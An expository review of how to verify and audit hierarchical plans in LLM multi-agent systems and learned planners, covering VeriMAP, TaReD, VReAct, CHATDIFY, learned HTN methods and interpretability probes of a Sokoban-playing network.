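*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* presents VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes run-time tests along with the plan. Each subtask comes with an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and several tests of the result. Some tests are short Python programs, which suit formats and numbers, and others are plain-language criteria for an LLM judge. The agent that does the subtask (the executor) never sees the user's request, so the tests have to specify what the rest of the plan needs from that subtask.

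A program called the coordinator then works through the subtasks in an order that respects their dependencies:

1. The executor does the subtask and returns the named outputs.
2. The verifier runs every test and rejects the result if any test fails.
3. After a rejection, the executor tries again with its earlier result and the reason for the failure, up to three attempts in all.
4. If the third attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan. It receives the old plan and a record of the failed subtask and the two generations of subtasks that fed into it.

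Execution restarts from the beginning of the new plan, and the system gives up after five plans.

One of the paper's examples shows why a test may need more than the latest result. The problem is to find a value of $x$ that never solves

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

whatever the value of $a$. Solving for $a$ gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, and the executor proposed both. But at $x = -2$ the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every $a$. Only 2 is correct. In a version of the system with a general LLM judge, the judge had only the previous step's result to go on and accepted $-2$. In VeriMAP, the step also received the equation from the first step. Its Python test rejected the answer, and the executor corrected it on the next attempt.

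The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on five benchmarks. The planner was gpt-4.1, and the cheaper gpt-4o-mini did the subtasks and judged the plain-language tests. The single agent used gpt-4.1 throughout.

| Benchmark | Single ReAct agent | Plan, no tests | Plan, general judge | VeriMAP | VeriMAP, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
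| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 31.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 89.2 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 32.0 |

Planning without tests did worse than a single strong agent on every benchmark. VeriMAP recovered that loss and beat the version with the general judge by about 12 percentage points on the two hardest benchmarks. The tests may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with the general judge builds on a system that also lacked structured outputs.

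The advantage over a single agent is less certain. On Olympiads it was only 0.4 points with gpt-4.1. The 9.8-point gain the paper highlights came from using the reasoning model o3 as the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 64.6% of the MultiHopRAG questions, while the same model working alone solved 84.4%. The paper suggests that when a model is very good at a task, writing a good plan can be harder than doing the task. The weaker executor may also have contributed to the gap.

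The last column shows what happens when a rejected result goes on to the next subtask. Success fell by more than 9 points on the two hardest benchmarks and by 3 to 4 points on the others. The paper attributes this drop to the loss of replanning, but the one-pass version also rules out second attempts at a subtask, so the drop reflects both changes. With the general judge, further attempts and new plans brought no gain on BigCodeBench-Hard, presumably because the judge accepted almost everything.

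VeriMAP usually costs about a tenth of a cent more per task than a single agent. Most of the money goes to the executor. On programming tasks, the verifier costs less than a general judge would, because running a Python test doesn't require a model call.

### When the planner marks its own work

In VeriMAP, the same planner writes each subtask and its test, so the test can miss the same problems the planner missed, as an LLM judge can. If the planner overlooks the currencies, its test for step 3 will accept a `north_rise` of 30,000. The executor cannot catch the error because it has no information about which currency South uses.

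The paper's error analysis suggests that this problem is serious on hard tasks. The next table shows two kinds of mistake for VeriMAP's tests. The percentages appear to be shares of all tasks, since correct answers and wrong but accepted answers never total more than 100%.

| Benchmark | Wrong result, tests passed | Right result, tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval | 2.1% | 18.6% |
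| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads | 55.4% | 1.0% |

On Olympiads, VeriMAP was right on 41.2% of the problems, so an answer that had passed every test was still more likely to be wrong than right. This figure understates how much the tests helped, because it leaves out mistakes that were corrected on a second attempt. But a user who sees only the final "passed" learns very little about whether the answer is right. The general judge was worse, accepting wrong answers on 65.4% of the problems.

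Programs are easier to test because the planner can write sample inputs and expected outputs. If the planner does not know the answer to a competition problem, it can often test only the answer's form. On programming tasks, VeriMAP rejected many correct results, and it made this mistake more often than it accepted wrong ones. Rejecting a correct result leads to extra attempts but does not mislead anybody.

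An obvious remedy is to have a different model or a person write the tests for the top-level subtasks from the user's request, before seeing the plan. There would then be a test that both rises must be in the same currency, even if the planner hadn't thought of it. VeriMAP's experiments did not include this setup.

### When a parent task may close

Tests on subtasks are not enough to determine when the parent task is finished. Steps 1 and 2 of "Collect the figures" may both have stopped, but the task is not complete if step 2 stopped because it could not find the accounts.

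*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires that, before a parent task closes, no subtask has unfinished obligations and the outputs the parent needs are available. The parent then judges from the actual results whether its own goal has been met. Each subtask returns a status, a summary and its outputs. If the status is "completed", the next subtask can normally start. If the subtask failed or is unsure, control returns to the parent, which can repair or replace the remaining plan.

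The rule also lets a subtask start only when every subtask it depends on has closed and each of its inputs refers to a stored value. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must find a project deadline in an email and add it to the to-do app Todoist. The first subtask returns the text of the email. The parent extracts the date, closes that subtask and passes the date to the second, which creates the to-do item. The parent still has to check the result against the original request, because an item without a due date would also have an identifier and a status of "completed".

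A parent should treat the status and summary in a report as claims by the agent that did the work, but it can examine an output directly. If `south_sales` has a row for each year, the parent can conclude that both years are there, but not that the figures are audited unless the table also records which document they came from. TaReD stores the origin of each value when it is known but allows later steps to use values with no recorded origin. For a restriction such as "audited figures only", the parent should stay open if a value's origin is missing.

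Finishing every subtask also does not prove coverage. If the planner never asked for North's first year, every subtask can be finished without it, and the rule detects the gap only if the parent's list of required outputs mentions both years. ReCAP has a step that can help find such gaps. Its model writes a full list of subtasks and starts the first one. After each subtask, the system gives the model the parent's latest reasoning and remaining subtasks again, and the model revises the list. If the list runs out before the task is complete, the model has to confirm that the parent is done or add more subtasks.

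Nothing outside the model checks that confirmation, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Many of ReCAP's remaining failures on easier recipes look like tasks that ended too early, such as a sandwich without its final cut or a finished dish in the wrong place. A program could catch both errors if it had an exact description of the finished dish.

ReCAP still did much better than ReAct on long tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed 70% of kitchen tasks in which every action finishes instantly, compared with 38% for ReAct. When cooking took time, ReCAP completed 53% and ReAct 24%. The two did equally well on short fact-checking tasks. On one recipe, success fell from 80% to 55% when the system left out the reasoning on returning to a parent task, so the information passed back to the parent appears to matter. The extra context makes ReCAP more expensive to run, at $118 for 134 household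 tasks compared with $38 for ReAct.

TaReD's results provide limited evidence about closing tasks, because most of its gain over ReAct seems to come from finding the right tools. On a benchmark with 457 tools across nine apps, TaReD completed 69.3% of the tasks when it could search the whole collection, while ReAct completed 51.3% with a preselected set. When Mao and colleagues gave TaReD a preselected set as well, it also completed 51.3%. Neither paper tested its closing rule separately.

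### A wrong chain of acceptable answers

A run can go wrong even when every completed subtask returns an acceptable answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes catching such failures with one check for each level of a plan, an idea taken from software testing. The first check compares each result with the step that asked for it. The second compares the combined results with the decomposition, and the third compares the final answer with the user's request. A rejection sends the work back to the level the check covers. Each check starts with a program, which costs nothing to run, and can add an LLM judge.

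Their small pilot study had the first and third checks but not the second, and one of its questions shows why the second is needed. An Italian navigator explored, for England, the east coast of the continent on which Ignacio Esparza was born. Who was the navigator's son? The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent produced this plan:

| Subtask | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Find Esparza's region of birth | Guadalajara, in Mexico (correct) |
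| 2. Find a person whose name is linked to that region, then that person's father, a navigator | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| 3. Find who explored the east coast of the region in result 2 | James Cook (wrong) |
| 4. Find the navigator named in result 3 | No answer before the budget ran out |

All three answers passed. Each was of the expected type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved, and no tool had reported an error. The final check had nothing to examine. But subtask 2 returns a person, and subtask 3 needs a region. A simple comparison of types would have rejected the chain at that point without calling a model.

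This mismatch was present before the run started, so static artefact matching could have found it if the plan had declared a type for each result. The plan also has a coverage gap, since it has no subtask for identifying the continent or the navigator's son. A run-time check between levels would be more useful when the types agree but the content does not, for example if subtask 2 had returned the wrong region.

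### What the VReAct pilot can support

Afoud and Wu used five questions and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for every role. They ran each main version of the system twice per question:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 0 of 10 |
| ReAct with a planner | 0 of 10 |
| Checks, no planner | 8 of 10 |
| Checks and a planner | 1 of 10 |

The versions without checks never gave an answer. They reached a 12-step limit or, with the limit removed, kept calling the same tool until the model's provider cut them off. The version with checks but no planner declined to answer in the two runs it did not get right.

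Four subtasks had to share 12 steps, so each got three, just enough to search, read and answer once. The system also lacked a check between levels, the one that would have examined the decomposition. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to conclude that planning is harmful once a system has checks.

The sample is even smaller than it looks. The paper reports that the second runs of both versions with checks repeated the first exactly, so there are really five results for each. (Two identical rounds cannot add up to a single correct answer, so one of these reports must be slightly off.)

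The comparison between versions with and without checks doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because the versions with checks also had loop controls, including one that blocked identical repeated actions. That control alone might have stopped the endless tool calls. Afoud and Wu point this out and plan to test the checks and loop controls separately.

A further version added LLM judges, and the one that checked plans rejected all five it was given. Its usual reason was that the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same, such as the person one step finds and the person the next step needs. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan could not fix this. The system then dropped the plan and treated the question as a single task, which gave the same results as having no planner. A plan judge should check whether the plan would work if each step succeeded,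 and leave the actual match to a run-time check. The prompt already included roughly this instruction, but the small model did not follow it.

Simple programs produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. An LLM judge produced the other when it detected that an agent had returned a placeholder instead of an answer. The researchers could then write the same check in three lines of code. Afoud and Wu recommend using a judge during development and writing programs to check for the mistakes it repeatedly catches. Judges would then be needed at run time mainly for questions of meaning.

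### Whether agents follow their own plans

Checking a plan is of limited use if the agent doesn't follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* measured how often this happens. Three models each wrote a plan and then ran as ordinary ReAct agents with that plan in the prompt. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as preserved if every step it could match took place in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

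| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper summarises the first three benchmarks as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software repairs.

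Agents preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable because each step adds a chance of error, but an agent that followed each step 85% of the time would still preserve 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The actual decline is steeper, which suggests that agents also lose track of long plans.

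These rates are approximate because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people labelled 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

The researchers also built executors that take their steps directly from the plan, so the order is correct by design, but these executors can still run out of budget. For hierarchical plans on ALFWorld, which averaged 10 to 13 steps, agents completed 79–85% of the steps. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 84% of the tasks but finished the whole plan on only 37%. Many of the unfinished steps were evidently not needed, so a monitor that treated every skipped step as a failure would raise many false alarms. It would do better to check whether anything still depends on the skipped step's output or effect.

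DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% with the plan in the prompt to 84% with the hierarchical executor and 92% with an executor that tries several plans and picks the most promising run. Besides enforcing a plan, these executors divide the work differently or make several attempts, so the simplest executor, which follows one fixed plan, is a better test of enforcement. Compared with only putting the plan in the prompt, it raised success from 48% to 56% with DeepSeek-V4, from 54% to 55% with Qwen, and from 15% to 52% with Gemma. Enforcing a plan may therefore help most when the model is poor at following one on its own.

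### Static and run-time checks compared

Fan and Ma (2026) compared the two kinds of check in *CHATDIFY* by removing each in turn. Their system builds workflows for Dify, a platform on which people connect language models, searches and other tools. The static check looks for cycles, undefined variables, incompatible types and missing settings. The run-time check runs the workflow on an invented input in an isolated copy of Dify, and an LLM judge decides whether the output meets the request. The system can revise a workflow that fails, with up to three rounds in total. The table gives the percentage of 100 tasks that succeeded.

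| Checks | Qwen-3.7 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 96 | 91 | 75 |
| Run-time only | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Static only | 73 | 71 | 44 |
| Neither | 71 | 60 | 33 |

The run-time check appears to contribute far more than the static check. Adding it to the static check raised success by 20 to 31 percentage points, while adding the static check to the run-time check raised it by 3 to 8. The static check also reduced token use. With GLM-5.1, a task used 348,000 tokens on average with both checks and 426,000 with the run-time check alone, probably because finding a structural fault takes fewer tokens before the workflow runs.

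The size of the gain from the run-time check is doubtful, however. The "static only" results are identical, in both success and tokens, to the complete system's results after one round, so the versions without the run-time check may have had no further rounds to make repairs. If so, much of the gain could come from having more attempts.

The scoring also favored the run-time check. A workflow counted as a success if it passed the static check, ran without errors on one test input and satisfied the same LLM judge that had guided the repairs. That judge used the same model as the system that built the workflow. Fan and Ma acknowledge that the scores may be too high. Testing each workflow on several inputs with independent judges would show how much of the improvement is real.

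### Tracing a wrong result to its source

When a run has failed, the step where the failure shows up is often not the one that caused it. A reviewer can find the source by working backwards through the data and then up the plan tree:

1. Start with the wrong answer. If the step that produced it handled its inputs correctly, move to the input that is wrong and repeat.
2. At the first step with correct inputs and a wrong output, compare what the step did with its assignment. If it did not follow the assignment, the fault is in execution.
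3. If it did follow the assignment, move up to its parent task. Keep going up until reaching a task whose own assignment was correct. The fault is in the way the planner split that task.

Suppose the agent names South because step 2 used a draft figure. The comparison in step 5 and the subtraction in step 4 were both correct, so the reviewer traces the error to `south_sales`. The agent at step 2 was told only to get South's sales, and it did. The parent task, "Collect the figures", specified audited accounts, so the planner, not the agent at step 2, lost the restriction when it split that task. If the root task also lacked the word "audited", the planner must have lost it when it first read the user's request.

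The same method works for the question about the navigator. Subtask 4 ran out of budget, but the inputs to subtasks 3 and 4 were already wrong. Subtask 2 had the correct input, Guadalajara, but it was assigned to find a navigator through a person whose name is linked to Guadalajara, which does not lead to the answer. The fault is therefore in the original split. Afoud and Wu traced this failure by hand. Their system is meant to report the level of the last rejection, but without a check on the decomposition it could not have identified the correct level.

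Repairing the suspected fault and rerunning the affected steps gives stronger evidence. In the two-shops example, the reviewer adds "audited" to step 2 and reruns steps 2, 4 and 5. If the answer changes to North, the missing word was probably the cause. Language models do not always give the same result twice, so the reviewer should run both versions several times.

This test can mislead when there are two faults. Suppose step 2 uses the draft figure and step 3 also omits the currency conversion. The agent then compares 30,000 for North with 35,000 for South and names South.

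| Repair | North's rise | South's rise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 35,000 | South |
| Audited figure only | 30,000 | 30,000 | Tie |
| Currency conversion only | 33,000 | 35,000 | South |
| Both | 33,000 | 30,000 | North |

Repairing either fault alone doesn't give the right answer, so a method that must attribute the failure to one agent and one step would miss one of the two faults. Comparing each assignment with its parent would find both.

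How far back the record goes also limits what an automatic system can diagnose. After a failure, *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* gives its planner the failed subtask and two generations of earlier ones. For the navigator question, that would reach from subtask 4 back to subtask 2, where the first wrong result appeared. If the chain had one more subtask, the planner would not receive that result and might repeat the mistake in its new plan, although it would still have the old plan to examine.

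Finding the source of a failure also shows how much work to repeat. VeriMAP starts over, even if most of the results were sound. Afoud and Wu would redo only what depends on the faulty split. In their software repair example, one edit changes how a program writes timestamps and another changes how it reads them. Each edit passes its own tests, but together they break three older tests. The fault is in the agreement between the edits, so the system would revise that agreement and redo only the edits that rely on it.

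This requires the log to contain each agent's assignment and inputs as well as its result. Without the assignments, a reviewer could see that the agent on step 2 had opened a draft report, but not whether anyone had told it to use audited accounts.

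## Auditing planners that were learned

If a planner has learned how to split tasks, one flaw in what it learned can appear in every plan it writes. Checking the plans one at a time finds the same fault repeatedly, so it makes sense to examine the planner too. How to do that depends on how much of the hierarchy an auditor can read. Some learned planners have explicit methods, some show only the subgoals they set, and some represent the plan only inside a neural network.

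### Learning methods from example plans

People usually write HTN methods by hand, but a program can also extract them from plans that worked. *HTN-MAKER* (Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter, 2008) describes a program that takes starting states, plans that solve problems from those states, and a list of tasks with their preconditions and effects. The program finds the parts of each plan that accomplish one of the tasks and builds methods from them. Given the five steps of the two-shops plan and the task "Collect the figures", it could find that both sales tables exist after step 2 and make steps 1 and 2 the subtasks.

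A newer approach learns from a language model's suggestions while the planner is running. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN, which asks ChatGPT for a decomposition when it has no suitable method. In the paper's example, a drone has to rescue Maria from Zulu. ChatGPT suggests flying to Zulu, picking Maria up, flying back to the safe haven and setting her down. Once a verifier task confirms that Maria is at the safe haven, the program replaces Maria, Zulu and the drone with variables and stores the result as a method. The planner can then plan John's rescue without another query. A query takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

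The new method also needs preconditions. The program finds them by goal regression, which works backwards from the task's effect $E$ through the $m$ steps:

$$R_m = E, \qquad R_{i-1} = (R_i \setminus \mathrm{eff}_i^+) \cup \mathrm{pre}_i$$

Here $\mathrm{eff}_i^+$ is what step $i$ makes true and $\mathrm{pre}_i$ is what it requires. At each step, the program removes the conditions the step achieves and adds the ones it needs. The conditions that remain at the start, $R_0$, become the method's precondition.

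Suppose ChatGPT splits "Find North's rise in dollars" into two steps: getting North's sales table, then subtracting and converting. The effect is a rise in dollars. The plan needs the sales table and an exchange rate before the second step, and North's audited accounts and the exchange rate before the first. If a variable replaces North, the method applies to any shop with audited accounts, as long as there is an exchange rate.

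### How a learned method overgeneralises

That method gives the wrong answer for South, whose accounts are already in dollars. It still multiplies South's rise of 30,000 by 1.10 and gets 33,000. North's rise is also 33,000 dollars, so the agent reports a tie.

The mistake comes from the conversion step's description, which should have required figures in euros. Regression can only collect conditions in the step descriptions. A verifier task would not help either, since it relies on the same description.

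Variables cause a different problem when two of them stand for the same thing. Suppose the example plan saves North's table in one file and South's in another. The learned method has a variable for each file, and a planner may fill both with the same file, so that the second table overwrites the first. The regression formula that Xu and Muñoz-Avila print ignores what a step makes false, so it never adds the condition that the files must differ. This does no harm in the original example, where the steps had already succeeded. ChatHTN's verifier would catch the overwritten table in a later plan, but a standard HTN planner has no such check.

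A condition can also be too easy to satisfy. Every task in the paper's system has a termination method, which does nothing if the task's effect is already true. For the task of checking a location for survivors, the printed condition is `not(at(?survivor,?loc))`. Under the paper's definition of when a method applies, one survivor who is not at the location is enough to satisfy this condition. If Maria has been rescued but John is still waiting there, the check could end because Maria is gone. The condition should require that no survivor is at the location. The program may handle this correctly, but an auditor should test the rule in a state with one survivor rescued and one left behind.

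Testing each learned method by itself is not enough, because methods that work separately can fail together. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues recall that in earlier work, methods learned from a single plan always gave correct results. As the program learned more methods from other plans, the methods interacted in unexpected ways, and some of the resulting plans no longer accomplished the task.

### Testing a rule set on new problems

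A learned rule set can be unsound, which means that it produces plans that do not accomplish the task, or it can have gaps, which means that it produces no plan for a problem that has one. Testing for both requires problems that the learner has not seen:

1. Solve each problem with an ordinary planner that uses only the steps and ignores the methods. This shows whether a solution exists.
2. Run the HTN planner with the learned methods, and turn off any language model that could fill gaps.
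3. Execute each plan in a simulator or the real system, and test the result against the original request.
4. If a plan fails, go down its plan tree to the lowest task whose subtasks ran but did not achieve its effect. The method used there is the first suspect.
5. If the planner finds no plan, look for the task where it got stuck.

| Does a solution exist? | Result with the learned methods | Likely explanation |
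|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct plan | No fault found |
| Yes | Wrong plan | Unsound method or wrong step description |
| Yes | No plan | Missing method, precondition too strict, or search cut short |
| No | A plan | Unsound method or wrong step description |
| No | No plan | Correct result |

For the third step, the auditor needs a test that does not rely on the learner's own descriptions. Otherwise South's doubly converted rise would pass again. The problems also have to vary in ways that can expose a fault. For example, if every shop reports in euros, adding more shops will never expose the conversion fault.

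If a planner produces no wrong plans on 100 randomly chosen test problems, its true share of wrong plans could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The test also doesn't check methods that the planner never chose. An auditor can test those directly by generating states that satisfy a method's precondition, including states where two variables stand for the same object, and running its subtasks.

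*Learning to do HTN planning* (2006) shows how gaps in learned rules shrink as the learner sees more examples. Its program started with no information about the methods and usually needed at most about 200 example plans to learn a complete set of rules. With half the examples it needed, it could usually solve more than three quarters of the test problems. A rule set that still fails on up to a quarter of new problems might look complete to someone who tests it on a few familiar ones.

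Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested learning only within single problems. In a package-delivery domain and a search-and-rescue domain, they removed one hand-written method at a time and ran ten random problems three times each. With learning, the planner made fewer calls to GPT-4-turbo and solved at least as many problems. The program deleted its learned methods after every problem, so a method learned from moving one of the five packages in a delivery problem could help with the next package but was never tried on a new problem. The results are good evidence that learning reduces queries within a problem, but they don't show how often the learned methods would overgeneralise if the planner kept them.

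### When a language model writes the planning model

A language model can also write the whole planning model, including the steps, tasks and methods, from a plain-language description. In November 2025, *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* reported a test of this on 2,270 problems from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in five domains. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote each model twice, once without a hierarchy, in PDDL, and once with a hierarchy, in HDDL. A program extracted the parts of the model from Gemini's answer, and a planner called Aries tried to solve the problem.

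| | Without a hierarchy | With a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Program could parse the answer | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| Syntax was valid | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| Planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.7%) |

The program could parse about 36% of the answers overall. Parsing rates were similar with and without a hierarchy, but far fewer of the hierarchical models had valid syntax. PlanBench describes every action in detail but contains no decompositions, so Gemini had to invent the hierarchy as well as translate the actions. The gap therefore reflects a harder task as well as a less familiar notation. Gemini also had no chance to correct its errors, and newer models have long since replaced this inexpensive one, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current models.

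The paper sorts the failures into four classes, which remain useful whatever the model:

- Parsing error: the program can't extract some part of the answer.
- Syntax error: the planner can't load the planning model.
- No plan found: the planner starts searching but finds nothing, for example because a stacking action never makes it true that one block is on another.
- Wrong plan found: the planner returns a plan that does not solve the original problem.

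Unlike the first three failures, a wrong plan does not stop the process with an error. In the paper's example, the method for moving a block to the table lacks the subtask of unstacking it. The planner finds a plan that follows this method and reports success, although the plan is probably incomplete. Verifying the plan against the same methods would not reveal the problem. The 17 hierarchical successes in the table therefore count problems for which the planner found any plan, and the number of correct plans may be lower.

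Comparing the plan with a known solution does not show whether the planning model is correct, because sound plans can differ and a faulty model may happen to produce the right plan for one problem. A reference planning model would not be enough either, since two quite different models can describe the same task correctly. The paper suggests running the plans in simulated environments and judging the model by the agent's behaviour. Reusing each set of methods on other problems from the same domain would also help. In the experiment, Gemini wrote a new planning model for every problem, so each set of methods was used on only one problem.

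Having the language model write only the heuristic that guides the search is much safer. In experiments by Meneguzzi and colleagues, language models wrote heuristics while the methods stayed fixed. Their planner never discards an option because of its heuristic score, even if the score is infinite. A bad heuristic can make the search slow enough to run out of time, but it cannot add a wrong decomposition to the plan.

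### When only the subgoals are visible

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program learns two policies, or rules for choosing what to do next, by trial and error from rewards. The upper policy sets a subgoal every so often, and the lower policy chooses the individual moves and earns a reward for reaching the subgoal or getting close to it. An auditor can see these subgoals, but there are no written methods explaining why achieving them should complete the task.

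A good subgoal must be reachable and must lead to the final goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a subgoal can be reachable without leading to the final goal. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent.

| Subgoal for one box | Reachable? | Can the player still finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a wall | No | – |
| In a corner without a target | Yes | No |
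| Next to its target | Yes | Only if the player can get to the opposite side of the box |

The third row shows why it is not enough to test the subgoal as written. "Box next to its target" describes many positions, and the lower policy decides which one actually results. For a state $s$ and subgoal $g$, let $\rho(s,g)$ be the chance that the lower policy reaches $g$ in the time allowed, and let $W(s,g)$ be the chance that the system then completes the task, averaged over the states in which the lower policy really stops. The chance of finishing the task by way of $g$ is

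$$\rho(s,g) \times W(s,g)$$

If the lower policy reaches a subgoal 95% of the time but the system can finish the task from only 20% of the resulting states, the chance of finishing through that subgoal is 19%. Reporting only reachability would make the subgoal look much better than it is.

To estimate both numbers, the auditor freezes the two policies, records the subgoals that the upper policy sets on new tasks, and restarts the simulator many times from the state in which each subgoal was set. Repeated failure does not prove that a subgoal is impossible, because the lower policy may simply lack the skill. In a small environment, an exhaustive search can show whether the subgoal is reachable. An impossible subgoal is a fault in the upper policy, while one that only a better lower policy could reach might require more training.

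An unreachable subgoal is not always harmful. If the upper policy sets a point just beyond a wall, the lower policy may end up in the right place by heading towards it. The auditor should therefore also compare the whole system with a version that receives random reachable subgoals and one that receives only the final goal. If all three do equally well, the learned subgoals contribute nothing. The auditor has to repeat the tests after further training, because changes in the lower policy can make old subgoals reachable or unreachable.

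Language-model agents that delegate to other agents can fail in the same way. The web agent that relied on a clearance filter it had not seen may have given its lower-level agent an impossible subgoal. Restarting the lower-level agent from a saved copy of the page would show whether it can ever succeed. This is harder on a live website because the page can change between attempts and some actions, such as placing an order, should not be repeated.

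### Reading a plan inside a network

Some networks learn to play Sokoban well without being built to plan and without writing a plan down. Several studies have examined one family of these networks, called DRC, because it plays better when given extra time before its first move. The version in these studies has three layers and runs them three times before each move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy with only 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

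A Sokoban plan has two natural levels. The upper one consists of the routes that the boxes take to their targets, and the lower one consists of the player's own moves. (The papers call the player the agent.)

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for both levels. A probe is a small model trained to extract specific information from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, so each had just 160 adjustable values.

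A probe might compute a plan itself instead of finding one in the network. To test for this, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board image alone. These did far worse, so the network's activity must contain information about future moves that a simple probe can't work out from the board. The decoded plans also improved when the player had to stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation.

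Taufeeque and colleagues got similar results in 2024 on hard levels, where a greedy player gets stuck. Their probes had F1 scores, out of 100, of 86.4 for box moves and 72.3 for player moves. The box probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

### What changing the plan adds

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. An intervention tests for use by changing the internal activity and checking whether behaviour changes to match.

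Bush and colleagues did this on hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. For each possible answer $k$, a probe has a list of weights $w_k$ that it compares with the activity $g$ at a square. Adding those weights,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

pushes the network towards representing answer $k$ there. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the player then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. They used 200 levels for player routes and 200 for box routes, each set made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection.

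Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, instead tried to change single moves on standard levels. The 2025 study used no probes. It found that individual channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, directly represent moves in one direction, and it changed those channels.

| Test | Box plan changed | Player plan changed |
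|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues: player takes the long route (third layer) | 80.6% | 98.8% |
| The same test with random weights | 4.1% | 27.8% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024: player makes the chosen move | 49.3% | 7.1% |
| The same, if any of the other three directions works | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025: any other direction works, channels changed directly | 86.3% | 53.2% |

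The 98.8% and 7.1% for player moves come from very different tests, so they need not contradict each other. Bush and colleagues chose simple levels, blocked the whole short route and kept intervening for as long as needed. The 2024 study changed the plan at one square on a hard level, while activity at other squares still represented the old plan. When that study's interventions stopped, the network usually went back to a better plan.

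The player probe from 2024 shows the risk of relying on probes alone. It had a respectable F1 score of 72.3, yet changing what it read rarely changed the move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explain that the earlier probes also relied on channels that only correlated with the plan. Changing the right channels raised the success rate for player moves from 20.7% to 53.2%. They add that these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. Their test also included cases where the player was pushing one, so 53.2% probably understates the effect.

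A strong enough intervention can disrupt a network so badly that it moves at random, and some of those moves will match the target, so the random weights in the table matter. In the player test, interventions with random weights succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between sets of weights.

Changing the plan can also reveal preferences that don't show in ordinary play. The network loses 0.1 points for every move, so it should prefer short routes. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly planned box routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, and left a gap of two squares in each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. It seems to favour the route that connects to the target first. This is usually the shorter one, because the network extends its plans only a few squares at a time. A test on normal levels would therefore suggest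 that the network had learned to minimise distance.

### Whether the player's moves serve the boxes' moves

Finding both levels of a plan does not show that they are consistent. To push a box to the right, the player must stand on the square to its left and move right. If the network planned the push but sent the player to the other side, each level could look sensible on its own, yet the whole plan would fail.

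The evidence suggests that the lower level follows the upper one. When Bush and colleagues changed only the box plan, the player usually pushed the box along the new route, which requires different player moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found part of the mechanism in the network's weights. One channel for downward player moves copies a channel for downward box moves, shifted up by one square because the player must stand above the box to push it down. The player channels then extend the plan to find a path from the player to the box.

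However, none of the main results in the three studies measures how often the two plans agree. The copying mechanism is illustrated with an example, and Bush and colleagues report that the decoded plans often have flaws, such as one missing arrow. A direct measure would be easy to define. Let $B$ be the set of planned pushes $(x,d)$, where $x$ is the box's square and $d$ a step in the direction of the push. Let $P$ be the set of planned player moves $(y,d)$, where $y$ is the square the player leaves. The share of pushes that the player's plan supports is

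$$\frac{|\{(x,d) \in B : (x-d,\,d) \in P\}|}{|B|}$$

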